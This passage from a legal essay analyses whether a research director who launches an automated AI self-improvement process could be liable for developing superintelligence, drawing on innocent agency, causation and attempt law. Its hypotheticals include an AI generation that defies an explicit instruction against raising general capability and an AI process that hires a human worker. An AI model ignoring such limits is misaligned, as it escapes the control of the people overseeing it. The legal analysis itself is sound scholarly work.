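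Krook considers "tool" an outdated word for such systems and compares them to solicitors or estate agents, who act on a client's behalf. The comparison does not transfer easily to criminal law. A contract that an agent signs may bind the client, but Lord Diplock observed in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971) that "who sins through another sins himself" is not a maxim of criminal law. A user is not guilty of a crime merely because an AI agent working for them committed it.

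This is clearest in Krook's first scenario, in which a user tells an agent to make lots of money and the agent organises a pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that the user is not liable, because the user intended no crime. The other four scenarios involve a user who deliberately orders a crime, a user whom nobody can identify, a group of users, and a network of agents that instruct one another. Krook assesses four parties in each of the five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. In one, the user who ordered the crime is clearly liable. Ten depend on facts such as what the party knew, and in the other nine the party is not liable.

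The tally overstates the gap because it counts parties rather than crimes, and five of the nine parties that escape liability are AI agents, which nobody can prosecute anyway. When a user deliberately orders a crime, a court can convict that user even if everyone else goes free.

The hypothetical case could become more complicated if the AI system hired a person. Suppose that in May the process pays a freelance engineer to fix a fault in its training code, and she assumes it is an ordinary job. She is doing development work by any definition, and she is an innocent person, so the wording that excludes machines covers her conduct. Although the director never chose her, the mother in *Michael* never chose the nurse's son either. The prosecution would still have to show that the director caused the engineer's conduct through the AI system that hired her. If she knew what the code was for, she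 could be guilty herself, and her informed choice might count as an intervening act. Krook thinks that a worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions may be guilty through wilful ignorance.

### Offences that nobody can commit through another

Some offences, called nonproxyable, are worded so that only the person who does the act can commit them as a perpetrator. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor signalled to the driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus struck pedestrians behind it. The driver had reasonably relied on the signal, so he was not guilty of careless driving. The conductor had been careless, but he was not driving. Magistrates convicted him of aiding and abetting, but the High Court quashed the conviction because there was no offence for him to have aided. Alldridge thinks the outcome was right. If careless directions by people who are not driving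 became a serious problem, Parliament could make them a crime.

The defence in the hypothetical case would argue that "develop" should be read as "drive" was in *Thornton*. On that reading, the director could have committed the offence but did not, because the AI systems, which cannot commit an offence, did the developing.

Perjury raises the same difficulty. *Accomplice Liability* gives the example of a man who deceives a witness into giving false evidence. The witness believes the evidence, so he is not guilty. The man wanted the court to hear a lie, but perjury is false testimony under oath, and he never took an oath. The federal provision might help because it applies if the act would be an offence had the accused "or another" performed it. A prosecutor could argue that this condition is met because a witness who knowingly gave the false evidence would have committed perjury.

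Scholars disagree about whether courts should respect these limits. The American scholar Sanford Kadish called them "wholly technical". He saw no moral reason to spare someone for using an innocent person to commit a crime if we would punish them for helping a guilty person commit it. Alldridge replies that people are entitled to fair warning of what the law forbids, and that the wording of the offence provides it. In 1989 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a draft code that would have applied innocent agency even where the definition of an offence implied that the offender must act personally. Alldridge objected that this went far beyond the natural sense of the words. Parliament never enacted the code, and the Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) still listed innocent agency among the problems of the existing law.

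Calling the AI system a tool does not necessarily avoid the problem. In *Pratt v Martin* (1911), a man sent his dog onto somebody else's land. The offence required him to enter or be on the land, and the court held that he had done neither. The dog was as much his instrument as the one that fetched the newspaper, but a man does not enter a field by sending a dog into it, whereas he can take a newspaper by sending a dog for it. Alldridge raises the same doubt about burglary by a trained monkey or a robot.

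### Can a person "develop" a system that another system designed?

"Develop" seems closer to "take" than to "enter", because people already use it for work that machines do. When a company trains an AI model, an algorithm sets the model's numerical parameters, but people still say that the company developed the model. Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and people still say that Anthropic develops its own models.

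The bill's treatment of companies also suggests that a person can "develop" a system through others. The bill punishes companies as well as individuals, and a company can develop something only through the work of others. If "develop" were nonproxyable, no company could ever break the law as a developer. The defence could correctly reply that the law has special rules for attributing employees' acts to a company and that AI systems are not employees, but this does not explain why the verb itself should require personal work.

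The defence has a better argument, which is that in every familiar use of "develop", somebody chooses among the results. Biology produces a new wheat, but the plant breeder develops it by selecting which plants to keep. A publisher who commissions a novel and accepts whatever arrives has not written it. The director, who selects nothing after 1 March, may look more like the publisher.

A US court would also be wary of stretching the word to suit the purpose of the ban. In *McBoyle v United States* (1931), the Supreme Court refused to treat an aeroplane as a "motor vehicle" under a law against moving stolen vehicles between states, because the phrase ordinarily suggested something that runs on land. But McBoyle could plausibly claim that the statute gave him no warning. That claim would be weaker for a director who launches an automated programme to build more capable AI, because the director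 should expect people to call it AI development.

The strength of the defence would depend on what the director put into the launch command. Suppose the command sets a target that only a superintelligence could meet and has each better-scoring system replace the last. By fixing that rule, the director has done the breeder's selecting in advance. It is then natural to call the director the developer, even though a successor that the director has never seen designs the final system. If the first system is the director's tool, what it builds is the director's product, which then serves as a tool for the next round.

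If the director tells the system only to improve its own research ability, calling it a tool for development is less secure but still reasonable, since the director launched it to build better AI. The case is harder if the director asks for something else, such as a better way to design computer chips, and the system starts building successors without being told to. That director used the system as a tool, but not to develop AI. Similarly, the dog's owner in the textbook example would not have stolen a steak that the dog took from the neighbour's kitchen while fetching the newspaper.

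## Do the AI system's own choices cut the developer's link to the result?

If "develop" names an achievement, then to convict the director in ending B, the prosecution must prove that the launch caused the superintelligence that appeared six months later, even if the AI system counts as a tool. The defence will say that the AI systems' choices caused it instead.

### Factual and legal causation

Courts first consider factual causation, usually by asking whether the result would have happened but for the accused's act. *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester, 2017) illustrates this with *R v White* (1910). A man poisoned his mother's milk, but she died of an unrelated heart attack before the poison could work, so he had not killed her. Likewise, if the director's process stalled in July and a rival company's unrelated system crossed the line in September, the director would not have caused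 that result.

Factual causation should be easy to prove in ending B, because the forbidden result is the process's own output and the company's records should show which system built which. Hörnle's *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* lists causality among the difficulties of prosecuting the makers of a robot that injures someone, but that discussion concerns accidents.

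The but-for test is too broad on its own, because it also makes the director's grandparents a cause of the superintelligence. Courts therefore also require legal causation, a connection close enough to make it fair to hold the accused responsible. In English law, the accused's act must contribute significantly to the result, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. In *R v Smith* (1959), a soldier stabbed another with a bayonet. The men carrying the victim dropped him twice, and the medical officer gave him the wrong treatment. Smith had nonetheless caused the death, because the wound was still bleeding when the victim died. In *R v Jordan* (1956), the stab wound had largely healed, and the victim died because the hospital gave him a drug he was known not to tolerate. Simester treats the wound in *Jordan* as having no operating part in the death. The prosecution will want to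 show that the launch, like the wound in *Smith*, was still contributing significantly to the result in September.

### When another person's choice takes over

An intervening act can stop an earlier act from counting as the legal cause of a result. Under the standard formula, from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, a second person's intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if it is "free, deliberate, and informed", the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created, and the two are not acting together.

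The House of Lords applied this strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). According to *Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary on a New Zealand criminal law blog, Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin for Marco Bosque and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died. The law lords held that Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, because Bosque knew what he was doing and could have chosen not to do it. Lord Bingham noted exceptions for people who are young, vulnerable or not fully responsible, and for those who act under duress, out of necessity or because of deception or mistake.

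Sanford Kadish used the same rule in an influential 1985 article to explain why the law needs a separate category of accomplices. The philosopher Charles Capps summarises the argument in his 2020 dissertation, *Accomplice Liability*. On Kadish's account, a person does not commit a crime by causing a result through somebody else's voluntary act. In Capps's example, Alice pays Peter to take Violet's wallet while she distracts Violet. Peter commits the theft, and Alice is only his accomplice. But if Peter programs a drone to take the wallet, he is the thief, because the drone does not act voluntarily. Capps rejects the distinction and thinks that Alice commits theft too.

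Under this rule, the automation that the defence relies on may strengthen the director's legal link to the result. If the director had hired 100 engineers who knew what they were building, their free choices would have come between the director and the superintelligence, and the prosecutor might have needed accomplice liability. When machines replace the engineers, there are no such human choices between the director and the result.

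### What the rule protects

Glanville Williams, whom the House of Lords quoted in *Kennedy*, argued that persuading a person does not cause them to act in the sense that putting a kettle on a stove causes the water to boil, because the person still decides. The rule therefore treats the later actor's choices as their own. Calling Kennedy the cause of the injection would treat Bosque as if he had not decided to inject himself.

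The rule also benefits the earlier actor. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) asked why the law generally requires an accomplice to intend to help. He gave most weight to an ethic of individualism, in which people are not normally responsible for what others do, although he found this ethic hard to justify. He also gave the practical reason that people could not go about their ordinary affairs with much confidence if they had to worry about every crime somebody else might commit as a result.

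Neither purpose is a reason to give an AI system's choices the same legal effect as Bosque's. The law does not regard AI systems as responsible persons, so they have no autonomy of that kind to respect. Under Lord Bingham's exceptions, a young child's choices do not cut the link between the result and an adult who set the child to work, and it would be strange if a machine's choices did. The director also has little claim to protection from the choices of others, because the director started the process so that it would make these choices.

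Williams also argued that if an instigator counted as causing the crime, the distinction between perpetrators and accomplices would disappear. This argument does not apply to an AI system, which can be neither. However, the lack of anyone else to convict is not enough to make the director the cause. Bosque had committed no crime either, and the House of Lords accepted that nobody would be guilty of killing him.

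### Are the systems too unpredictable to be a mere means?

The defence could argue that comparing the system with a fuse, or with gravity, leaves out what is new about it. The system sets its own intermediate goals and invents its own methods, so its behaviour varies more from one launch to the next than a fuse's does.

That is a real difference, but it does not put the system in Bosque's position. Unpredictability is not what makes a human choice displace earlier causes. Bosque had asked for something to make him sleep, and Kennedy handed him a syringe ready for use. What followed was almost entirely predictable, yet Kennedy had not caused it. A deliberate human act also does not always break the chain. In *R v Pagett* (1983), Pagett fired at police while using a girl as a shield, and officers fired back and killed her. The courts held that Pagett had caused her death.

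*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) argues that Hart and Honoré's formula cannot explain such cases, because the officers fired deliberately and their conduct was culpable enough to support a civil claim for negligence. It also argues that it is strange for *Kennedy* to treat a person craving heroin as a model of free choice.

In *R v Wallace* (2018), the Court of Appeal extended the formula further. Berlinah Wallace had thrown sulphuric acid over her former partner, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. Some 15 months later, doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge thought that his choice and the doctors' actions broke the chain of causation, but the Court of Appeal held that a jury could find that Wallace had caused the death, because her attack had forced on him a choice he would never otherwise have faced. The jury ultimately did not convict her of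 murder.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* concludes that courts in practice weigh several factors. They generally ask whether the result was foreseeable, but hold people responsible for a result they intended even if it came about in an unforeseeable way. The accused's conduct must also have created the kind of risk that the prohibition is meant to prevent. A launch that may produce a superintelligence clearly creates such a risk. On this approach, the unpredictability of AI systems matters because it affects what was foreseeable, whether or not anyone regards the systems as agents.

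### Forty generations

Suppose the system launched on 1 March designs a successor, which designs the next, and so on until the 40th successor, which is the superintelligence of 1 September. Even someone with a 90% chance of guessing each design choice correctly would have only about a 1.5% chance of guessing all 40.

Simester argues that a physical cause can lose its influence even when each step leads to the next. He imagines dropping a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream that later splits into two channels. The ball's position at any moment depends on where it was just before, but over time the turbulence overwhelms the effect of where he dropped it, so he did not determine which channel it took. The defence could say that the director had no more influence over the 40th generation than Simester had over the ball's channel.

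The comparison works if the question is which design emerged, but the statute forbids superintelligence of any design. If both channels run into the same lake, someone who drops a ball into the stream can expect it to reach the lake without knowing which channel it will take. If the director's launch command set the target by which every generation chooses its successor, that target is still affecting the process at generation 39, much as Smith's bayonet wound was still bleeding when his victim died. A process that had no fixed target and reached superintelligence by luck would be closer to Simester's example.

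Two American cases in Open Casebook's *The Significance of Resulting Harm* show how much can depend on the route from act to harm. In *People v. Acosta* (1991), a man in a stolen car led police on a 48-mile chase in California. Two police helicopters following him collided, killing three people. Although an expert witness had never heard of such a collision, the court held that Acosta had caused the deaths because the result was not "highly extraordinary" in the circumstances. But it reversed his murder convictions because nothing showed he had consciously disregarded a risk to the helicopters.

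Under the test in *Acosta*, once the prosecution has proved factual causation, it can establish legal causation by showing that the defendant intended the result. As in *Michael*, a director who wanted the result would have no defence just because it came about in an unexpected way. If the director did not intend the result, the prosecution would have to show that the launch was a substantial factor in causing it and that it was not highly extraordinary. The result would be hard to call extraordinary, because the director had estimated a 30% chance of it.

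New York's highest court was more demanding in *People v. Warner-Lambert* (1980). A chewing-gum manufacturer knew from its insurer that dust in its factory could explode. The dust exploded and killed six employees, but nobody could establish what set it off. The court held that the evidence could not support the homicide charges, because nothing showed that the defendants foresaw or should have foreseen the trigger. A director who did not intend to create a superintelligence could cite this case and argue that nobody could have foreseen, for example, the new training method that generation 31 invented.

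The prosecution can reasonably reply that the dust needed a separate spark, whereas the launched process was designed to find new training methods, so the invention was part of what the director set in motion. An earlier decision of the same court, *People v. Kibbe* (1974), also supports a broader description of the route. Robbers had left a drunk man beside an unlit road in freezing weather, and a passing motorist hit and killed him. The court upheld their murder convictions even though he had not frozen to death. They were responsible for the danger from traffic, though they could not predict which driver would come along. Similarly, the director should be able to foresee that successors will find better methods without knowing what those methods will be.

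### Generation 12 ignores an instruction

The defence is stronger if the process departs from what the director asked for. Suppose the launch command allows the systems to make training code faster but forbids any increase in general capability. In late April, generation 12 ignores the prohibition. Its successors inherit the change, and generation 40 is a superintelligence.

If a human engineer had knowingly defied the instruction for reasons of her own, her choice might well have relieved the director of responsibility. Generation 12 is not a person, so a court would probably treat its disobedience as a malfunction. But the director did not intend to create a superintelligence, so the prosecution could not rely on the rule about intended results and would have to prove that this kind of failure was foreseeable.

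The company's own test records would be the best evidence. If its systems broke such instructions in 1% of tests, and the rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one breach over 40 generations would be about 33%. One breach may be enough if later systems inherit it. The director could then hardly call the failure extraordinary. The instruction also works against the defence, because it suggests that the director thought a rise in general capability was possible.

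The director would have a stronger defence if extensive testing had never produced such a breach. In *R v Roberts* (1971), where a woman jumped from a moving car to escape a man's advances, the court said that a victim's reaction breaks the chain of causation if it is so "daft" that no reasonable person could foresee it. A court could extend that reasoning to a wholly unexpected failure by a machine. The defence could add that the last 28 generations pursued a goal the director had forbidden, which makes it harder to describe the launch as a still-operating cause.

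### An outsider restarts the process

Human intervention can change the answer. Suppose that police halt the process at generation 13 on 1 May, as in ending A. An outsider who knows what the files are steals a copy and restarts the process on other machines, where it produces a superintelligence in the autumn. Hart and Honoré's formula fits the outsider exactly, because the outsider acts freely and knowingly, exploits what the director left behind, and is not working with the director.

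The director would probably not be the legal cause, even after launching the original process in the hope of producing a superintelligence. In *R v Latif* (1996), the House of Lords applied the same formula to drug smugglers after a British customs officer had carried their heroin into the country. The smugglers wanted the drugs to arrive, but the officer's deliberate act broke the causal link between their plan and the importation. A court that applied the *Acosta* test literally might reach a different result, because that test treats an intended consequence as sufficient. However, nobody in *Acosta* deliberately brought about the harm.

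Poor security would not necessarily change this. In Kadish's example, an employee tells a burglar the combination of his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch some papers for him. The employee knows that the burglar may come back to steal, and the burglar later does. Under the usual American rule, the employee is not an accomplice, because he risked helping with a burglary but did not intend to. A director who left the files badly protected would be in a similar position, unless the statute made careless storage a separate offence.

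A thief who thought the files were an ordinary coding assistant would not be making an informed choice, and the court would have to ask whether such a theft was foreseeable. If the thief took a copy while the original kept running, the theft would not affect what the original went on to produce.

The freelance engineer whom the process hires in May is a harder case if she knows what she is helping to build. If her repair only saved the process a few days, the launch would still contribute significantly to the result, as the stab wound in *Smith* did despite the poor treatment. But if the process would have stopped for good without her, the defence could plausibly argue that her choice broke the link between the director's choice and the result.

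### California's AB 316

California bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" the plaintiff alleges, but only in civil cases. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

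The legislature's analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), confirms that the rule applies in civil actions. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, and the accused can dispute it without raising a special defence. Criminal courts have also been wary of borrowing from civil law. In *Warner-Lambert*, the New York court refused to apply an expanded version of the civil rules on causation, and in *Wallace*, the Court of Appeal quoted an earlier warning against letting the "niceties" of civil causation into criminal law. A civil plaintiff must also show that the system did some harm, whereas a ban on developing superintelligence could apply before the system harmed anyone.

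AB 316 is limited even in civil cases, because the same section allows defendants to present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A developer in California cannot avoid paying damages simply by saying that generation 12 acted on its own, but can still try to show that nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

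## Is launching the process an attempt, like setting a time bomb?

If "develop" names an achievement, attempt is the most a prosecutor can charge in endings A and C. People accused of attempt often argue that they had not gone far enough to be guilty, since someone who has bought petrol and matches may still decide not to start a fire. The director cannot argue this, because he or she has nothing left to do after 1 March.

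### The last act

The idea that it matters whether the defendant has anything left to do goes back to *R v Eagleton* (1855). A baker had contracted to supply loaves to the poor of a parish, who gave him tickets in exchange. He handed over loaves that were too light, passed the tickets to a parish officer, and received credit for them in the officer's accounts. The fraud was discovered before the parish had paid him. The judges upheld his conviction for attempting to obtain money by false pretences. Baron Parke said that if the baker had still needed to do something, such as produce his vouchers to the board, the credit alone would not have been close enough to obtaining the money. But he had done "the last act, depending on himself", and only the parish's payment remained.

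Parke's words could mean that the last act is sufficient for an attempt or that it is necessary. Only the first reading has survived. *Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, a section of a US treatise, reports general agreement that an attempt has occurred by the time of the last act, but finds no jurisdiction that always requires that act. The main reason for not requiring it is that police could hardly ever prevent a shooting if the attempt began only when the gunman pulled the trigger. If AI cases required the last act, a prosecutor could not charge an attempt until the process was already running.

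Whether an act is the last act depends on what the accused believes. Suppose the director thinks the process needs no more human input, but a forgotten permission setting would have paused it in May until somebody approved a larger training run. The launch is still a complete attempt because the director believed nothing more was needed. The same is true of a gunman who pulls the trigger without knowing the gun is jammed.

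### A candle in a pan of turpentine

In *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901), Lincoln Peaslee, a Massachusetts carriage painter, planned to have his building burned using a candle as a timer. He had insured the building's contents for much more than they were worth. In one room he set out a pan of turpentine, with wood shavings, boxes and open cans of turpentine around it. The plan was to stand a thick candle on a block in the pan and light it. The candle would burn for three or four hours before the turpentine caught fire, so whoever lit it could be miles away by then.

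Nobody lit the candle, which stayed on a shelf about six feet from the pan. Peaslee offered his employee Clark $25, then $50, to light it, but Clark refused. Later that day they drove to within a quarter of a mile of the building, where Peaslee said he had changed his mind and turned the horse around.

Chief Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used Peaslee's case to describe the ordinary types of attempt. The accused may set natural forces in motion that would bring about the crime in the expected course of events if nothing interrupted them. Holmes's example was Peaslee's own candle, if somebody had lit it and the police had put it out. Or the accused may misjudge something, like a gunman who misses or a thief who picks an empty pocket. In both types, the accused has done his last act. Holmes thought that cases where the accused still has something to do raise new considerations, because he may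 change his mind. Preparation that comes very close to the crime can still be an attempt. How close it must come is a question of degree, and preparation may count as an attempt sooner if people fear the crime more.

Peaslee won his appeal because the indictment described the materials in the room but left out the offer to Clark. A majority of the court held that merely collecting materials, without a present intention to light them, was too remote to be an attempt. If Clark was to light the candle, the offer would have been Peaslee's last act, and the prosecution had to allege it. Holmes had no doubt that a properly drawn indictment could have led to a conviction, although he left open whether the crime was attempt or solicitation. A prosecutor in the hypothetical case should therefore charge the command of 1 March itself, not just the earlier purchase of chips and writing of code.

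### The modern tests

In England and Wales, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires an intent to commit the offence and an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to it. In *Regina v Gullefer*, Lord Lane read these words as a midway course that neither adopted the *Eagleton* test nor required the accused to reach a point of no return. An attempt begins when the accused "embarks on the crime proper". Gullefer had bet £18 on a greyhound that was losing. He climbed onto the fence and waved his arms, hoping the stewards would cancel the race and he would get his stake back. The court held that this was only preparation for stealing the stake from the bookmaker.

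It is hard to predict where a court will draw the line between preparation and attempt. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man hid in a school lavatory with a knife, rope and tape, but never approached a pupil. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment. Some critics thought the decision had brought back the last-act requirement. Morgan (2011), then Lord Chief Justice of Northern Ireland, rejected that reading in *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone*, where he applied an identically worded test.

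In November 2006 Stone forced his way into the parliament building at Stormont, lit the fuse of a bomb in a bag and kicked the bag into the foyer. He meant the bomb as a diversion and planned to walk on to the debating chamber, some 40 metres away, and kill the politicians Gerry Adams and Martin McGuinness. Guards overpowered him at the entrance. The Court of Appeal in Belfast upheld his convictions for attempted murder because lighting the fuse was already part of carrying out the plan. Lighting a fuse can therefore be part of an incomplete attempt, in which the accused still has the main work to do. If the director had planned to approve a larger training run on 1 May, the launch would not have been the director's last act, but an English jury could still find that it was an attempt.

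The Model Penal Code has a separate rule for complete attempts at result offences. Under section 5.01(1)(b), a person is guilty of an attempt if they do anything with the purpose of causing the result, or with the belief that it will follow, "without further conduct on his part". There is no additional test of how close the result was. If the person still has more to do, section 5.01(1)(c) requires a "substantial step" towards the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate their criminal purpose.

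The Code's list of acts that may qualify as a substantial step includes soliciting an innocent agent to carry out part of the offence. This item does not use the word "person", unlike the rule on perpetrators described earlier. But "solicit" suggests somebody who can be asked, so it is doubtful that the item covers a command to a machine. A prosecutor would not need this item if the launch was the last act.

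For an attempt, federal courts generally require intent and a substantial step toward the crime, a test they took largely from the Code. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill without defining "attempts", a federal court would probably apply this test, and starting the process would easily count as a substantial step.

There is a moral argument for treating a complete attempt as the clearest case. Jacobs (2011) observes in *Crossing the Line into Crime* that a person who has done everything possible may be just as culpable as one who succeeds, whereas someone still preparing may lack the resolve to go through with it. However, US jurisdictions often set the penalty for attempt at roughly half that for the completed crime (Weisberg, *The Story of Rizzo*). Under such a rule, a director would face a much shorter sentence in ending C than in ending B for the same act.

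### Stonehouse and his wife

Peaslee had tried to recruit a man who knew the plan, whereas the accused in the House of Lords case *Director of Public Prosecutions v Stonehouse* (1977) relied on his wife, who knew nothing. John Stonehouse, a British politician and former minister, disappeared from a Miami beach in November 1974, leaving behind a pile of clothes, according to the Los Angeles Times obituary *J. Stonehouse; Laborite Once Faked Death*. He had rehearsed the drowning and taken out five life insurance policies shortly before, as Brown recounts in The Spectator. His wife was the beneficiary, and he meant her to believe he was dead and claim the money. Police found him in Australia that December, before any insurer had paid.

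Stonehouse's conviction for attempting to obtain property by deception depended on two ideas. One, the last-act reasoning, explains why he had gone far enough. The news still had to reach England, his wife had to believe it and make a claim, and the insurers had to accept it, but he had nothing more to do. Lord Diplock regarded taking out the policies as mere preparation, but said that Stonehouse "crossed the Rubicon and burnt his boats" when he faked his death. In the hypothetical case, renting computing power and writing the launch script correspond to taking out the policies, and the command of 1 March corresponds to faking the death.

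Under the doctrine of innocent agency, Stonehouse would have been the only offender if his wife had claimed and received the insurance money. She would have claimed voluntarily, but her choice would not have been informed, because it would have rested on a false belief that he had created. By contrast, if Clark had accepted Peaslee's money and set the fire, Clark would have been the arsonist and Peaslee his accomplice.

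Whether staging a loss is an attempt can depend on who is to make the insurance claim. In *R v Robinson* (1915), a jeweller hid his stock, tied himself up and told the police that he had been robbed. He intended to claim on his insurance, but the police found the jewels before he had done so. The court quashed his conviction for attempting to obtain money by false pretences. He had staged the loss as thoroughly as Stonehouse staged his death, but he still had to write to the insurers himself. Stonehouse left the claim to his wife, so staging his death was his last act. A director who hands the remaining development work to AI systems has likewise completed their last act, and so becomes liable for attempt earlier than one who plans to do the work in person.

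*Stonehouse* helps the prosecution only if the full offence can be committed through another. The Theft Act 1968 defined "obtain" to include obtaining for another person or enabling another to obtain, so it did not matter that the money was to go to Stonehouse's wife. A statute that says only "develop" contains no such extension. If a court held that a person cannot "develop" a system through another, the attempt charge would fail even though the director had done the last act.

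The remaining steps in *Stonehouse* were also more predictable than those in a launched process. A widow who believes her husband has drowned will very probably claim on his life insurance. But the outcome was not certain, because insurers are cautious when there is no body and might have delayed payment for years. Neither the possible delay nor the number of people involved prevented a conviction. Stonehouse also had to remain hidden, since one telephone call home would have ended the fraud. The director similarly has to leave the stop control alone until 1 June, though whether the power to stop the process matters is a separate question.

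The trial judge in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Stonehouse* told the jury that the facts, if proved, amounted to an attempt. Three of the five judges in the House of Lords said that he should have left that question to the jury. They upheld the conviction anyway because no reasonable jury would have acquitted, and Lord Salmon said the point was as "plain as a pikestaff". An English judge therefore could not instruct a jury that launching the process was an attempt. Jurors might find this harder to decide than *Stonehouse*, where the defendant had faked his own drowning, and disagree about whether an automated series of training runs is preparation for creating superintelligence or part of creating it.

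Because Stonehouse had done everything in Florida, the court also had to decide whether English law applied to him. Lord Keith thought it enough that the act had an intended effect in England, as when somebody sends a bomb there from abroad. He gave the example of a rifleman in Scotland who fires across the River Tweed at a person in England. If the bullet lands in England but misses the person, the rifleman is guilty of attempted murder under English law, but if the gun misfires, English law does not apply to him, at least if the intended victim never notices. By this reasoning, a director who gave the command from New York to start a process in an English data centre could have committed an attempt in England once the process began to run there.

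In cases on territorial jurisdiction, "last act" has a different meaning. Buxton (1998), in *Regina v John Lawrence Manning*, used it for the event that completes an offence, whoever brings it about, such as a client signing a cheque in Athens. The launch would be the director's last act, but the last act in Buxton's sense would be whatever brings the superintelligence into existence.

### Programs that run after their author has left

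Prosecutors have already dealt with programs that do harm long after someone installs them. Three American cases involve employees or contractors who left destructive code in their employers' computers.

| Defendant | Trigger | What happened | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Lloyd, Omega Engineering | The first log-on after 30 July 1996, about three weeks after the company fired him | The code deleted the programs that ran the factory; losses of at least $10 million | Convicted in 2000 of completed computer sabotage; 41 months in prison |
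| Rajendrasinh Makwana, Fannie Mae | 31 January 2009 | A colleague found the script on 29 October 2008, five days after Makwana's dismissal, and it never ran | Convicted in 2010 of computer intrusion; 41 months in prison |
| Davis Lu, Eaton | The company disabling his account, on 9 September 2019 | The code locked out thousands of users; losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars | Convicted in 2025 of completed intentional damage; four years in prison |

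The trial judge set aside Lloyd's conviction after a juror said that news of a computer virus had influenced her, but a federal appeals court reinstated it in *United States v. Lloyd* (2001). Neither Lloyd nor Lu was at work when the damage occurred. In each case an innocent person performed the final human act, by logging on to the system in Lloyd's case and by closing a former colleague's account in Lu's. Prosecutors still charged Lloyd and Lu with the completed offence, and nobody suggested that the employee who logged on at Omega had destroyed its files.

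Lu named his program "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts. The name helped show who had written it and what would trigger it. He had also planted other code that crashed the company's servers while he still worked there, so his conviction did not depend on the delayed program alone.

Makwana's case is the closest to ending A. His script would have spread through Fannie Mae's network and destroyed its data, including mortgage records, if the colleague had not found it three months before the trigger date. In ordinary language, he attempted to destroy the data. The Justice Department described the conviction as one for computer intrusion, based on his transmission of the script. This doesn't show whether the offence was complete or attempted, because the federal computer crime statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, covers both. The statute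 defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of a program or system, so a prosecutor could argue that hiding the script inside one of the company's routine programs was already damage.

Congress punishes attempted and completed damage under the same section, with the same 10-year maximum when the damage is intentional, so the distinction matters less. Lloyd, whose code ran, and Makwana, whose code did not, received prison terms of the same length. The cases were nearly nine years apart, which limits the comparison, but they show that someone whose program is caught before it runs does not necessarily receive a light sentence.

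All three programs carried out instructions their authors had written. These cases are therefore good authority that a person can commit a crime through software while absent, but weaker authority on software that determines its own actions.

### Endings A and C

Because the director puts the chance of success at only 30%, an attempt charge requires proof that the director was trying to create a superintelligence. We assume for now that the prosecution has this proof.

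In ending A, the police halt the process on 1 May, as in Holmes's example of a lit candle that the police put out. The director has done the last act under *Eagleton*, and has gone beyond mere preparation under the 1981 Act because running the training process is the crime proper, if anything is. The director's conduct also meets section 5.01(1)(b) of the Model Penal Code, because the director acted with the purpose of causing the result and planned no further conduct.

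One old test would be harder to meet. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), which Weisberg discusses at length, four men with two loaded revolvers drove around the Bronx looking for a payroll messenger to rob. Police arrested them before they found him. New York's highest court reversed Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because an attempt had to come so near to the crime that "in all reasonable probability" it would have followed without the interruption. A process with a 30% chance of success does not meet that test.

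But a gunman who fires from so far away that he has only a 30% chance of hitting his victim has still attempted murder, and applying those words to the director would imply that the gunman has not. The men in *Rizzo* still had to find their victim and rob him, so the court asked how near they had come to the robbery itself. That question makes little sense for somebody who has already fired the gun or launched the process.

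If police had instead arrived on 28 February and found the director at the keyboard with the command typed but not entered, that would be an incomplete attempt at most, and the defence could draw some support from *Geddes*. An American court applying the substantial-step test would probably convict. If police had come in January, when the company was still renting computing power, the defence would be much stronger, especially if the same equipment could be used for lawful research.

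Ending C resembles Holmes's other type of attempt, in which the gunman misses. Holmes described the miss as a mistake "in a matter of nice estimate or experiment", and launching a process that turns out to be unable to reach superintelligence is a failed experiment. Proving afterwards that the design could never have worked would not help the director. Impossibility is no defence to attempt under section 1(2) of the 1981 Act, as Oxford University Press explains in guidance for criminal law students. Under the Model Penal Code, too, it does not matter that the method was bound to fail.

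Holmes suggested one limit in *Commonwealth v. Kennedy* (1897), a case about poisoned tea. He wrote that an act the accused expects to work without further effort is usually close enough to the completed crime to count as an attempt, "unless the expectation is very absurd". That exception might protect an amateur who tells a chatbot on a home laptop to become superintelligent, but not a research director who has a data centre and a reasoned estimate that the process has a 30% chance of working.

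Jacobs describes a disagreement among theorists that affects how comfortable one should be with a conviction in ending C. Subjectivists believe the accused deserves punishment for the intention, and that the act matters mainly as evidence of it. They would treat the director the same way in every ending. Objectivists require some harm or danger before the state punishes anyone. They could justify a conviction in ending A, where the process might have succeeded, but would find it harder to justify one in ending C if experts later showed there had never been any danger. English law is closer to the subjectivist view on this point.

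### Where the comparison with a time bomb fails

The differences between a launched process and a time bomb do not weaken the last-act argument, because none of them leaves the director with anything more to do on 2 March. They mainly affect what a prosecutor can prove.

A bomb has a fixed payload that an expert can examine. In *Stone*, a forensic scientist testified that some of the devices would have injured anyone standing within 5 to 10 metres. An engineer could likewise read Makwana's script and say what it would have destroyed. In ending A, the police recover generation 13 of a process that might have needed 40. An expert can test what generation 13 can do, but not what its distant successors would have been, because nobody had designed them yet. The surest way to find out would be to let the process continue, which would risk creating what the law forbids. The prosecution would have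 to rely on the launch command, the company's forecasts and the progress made so far.

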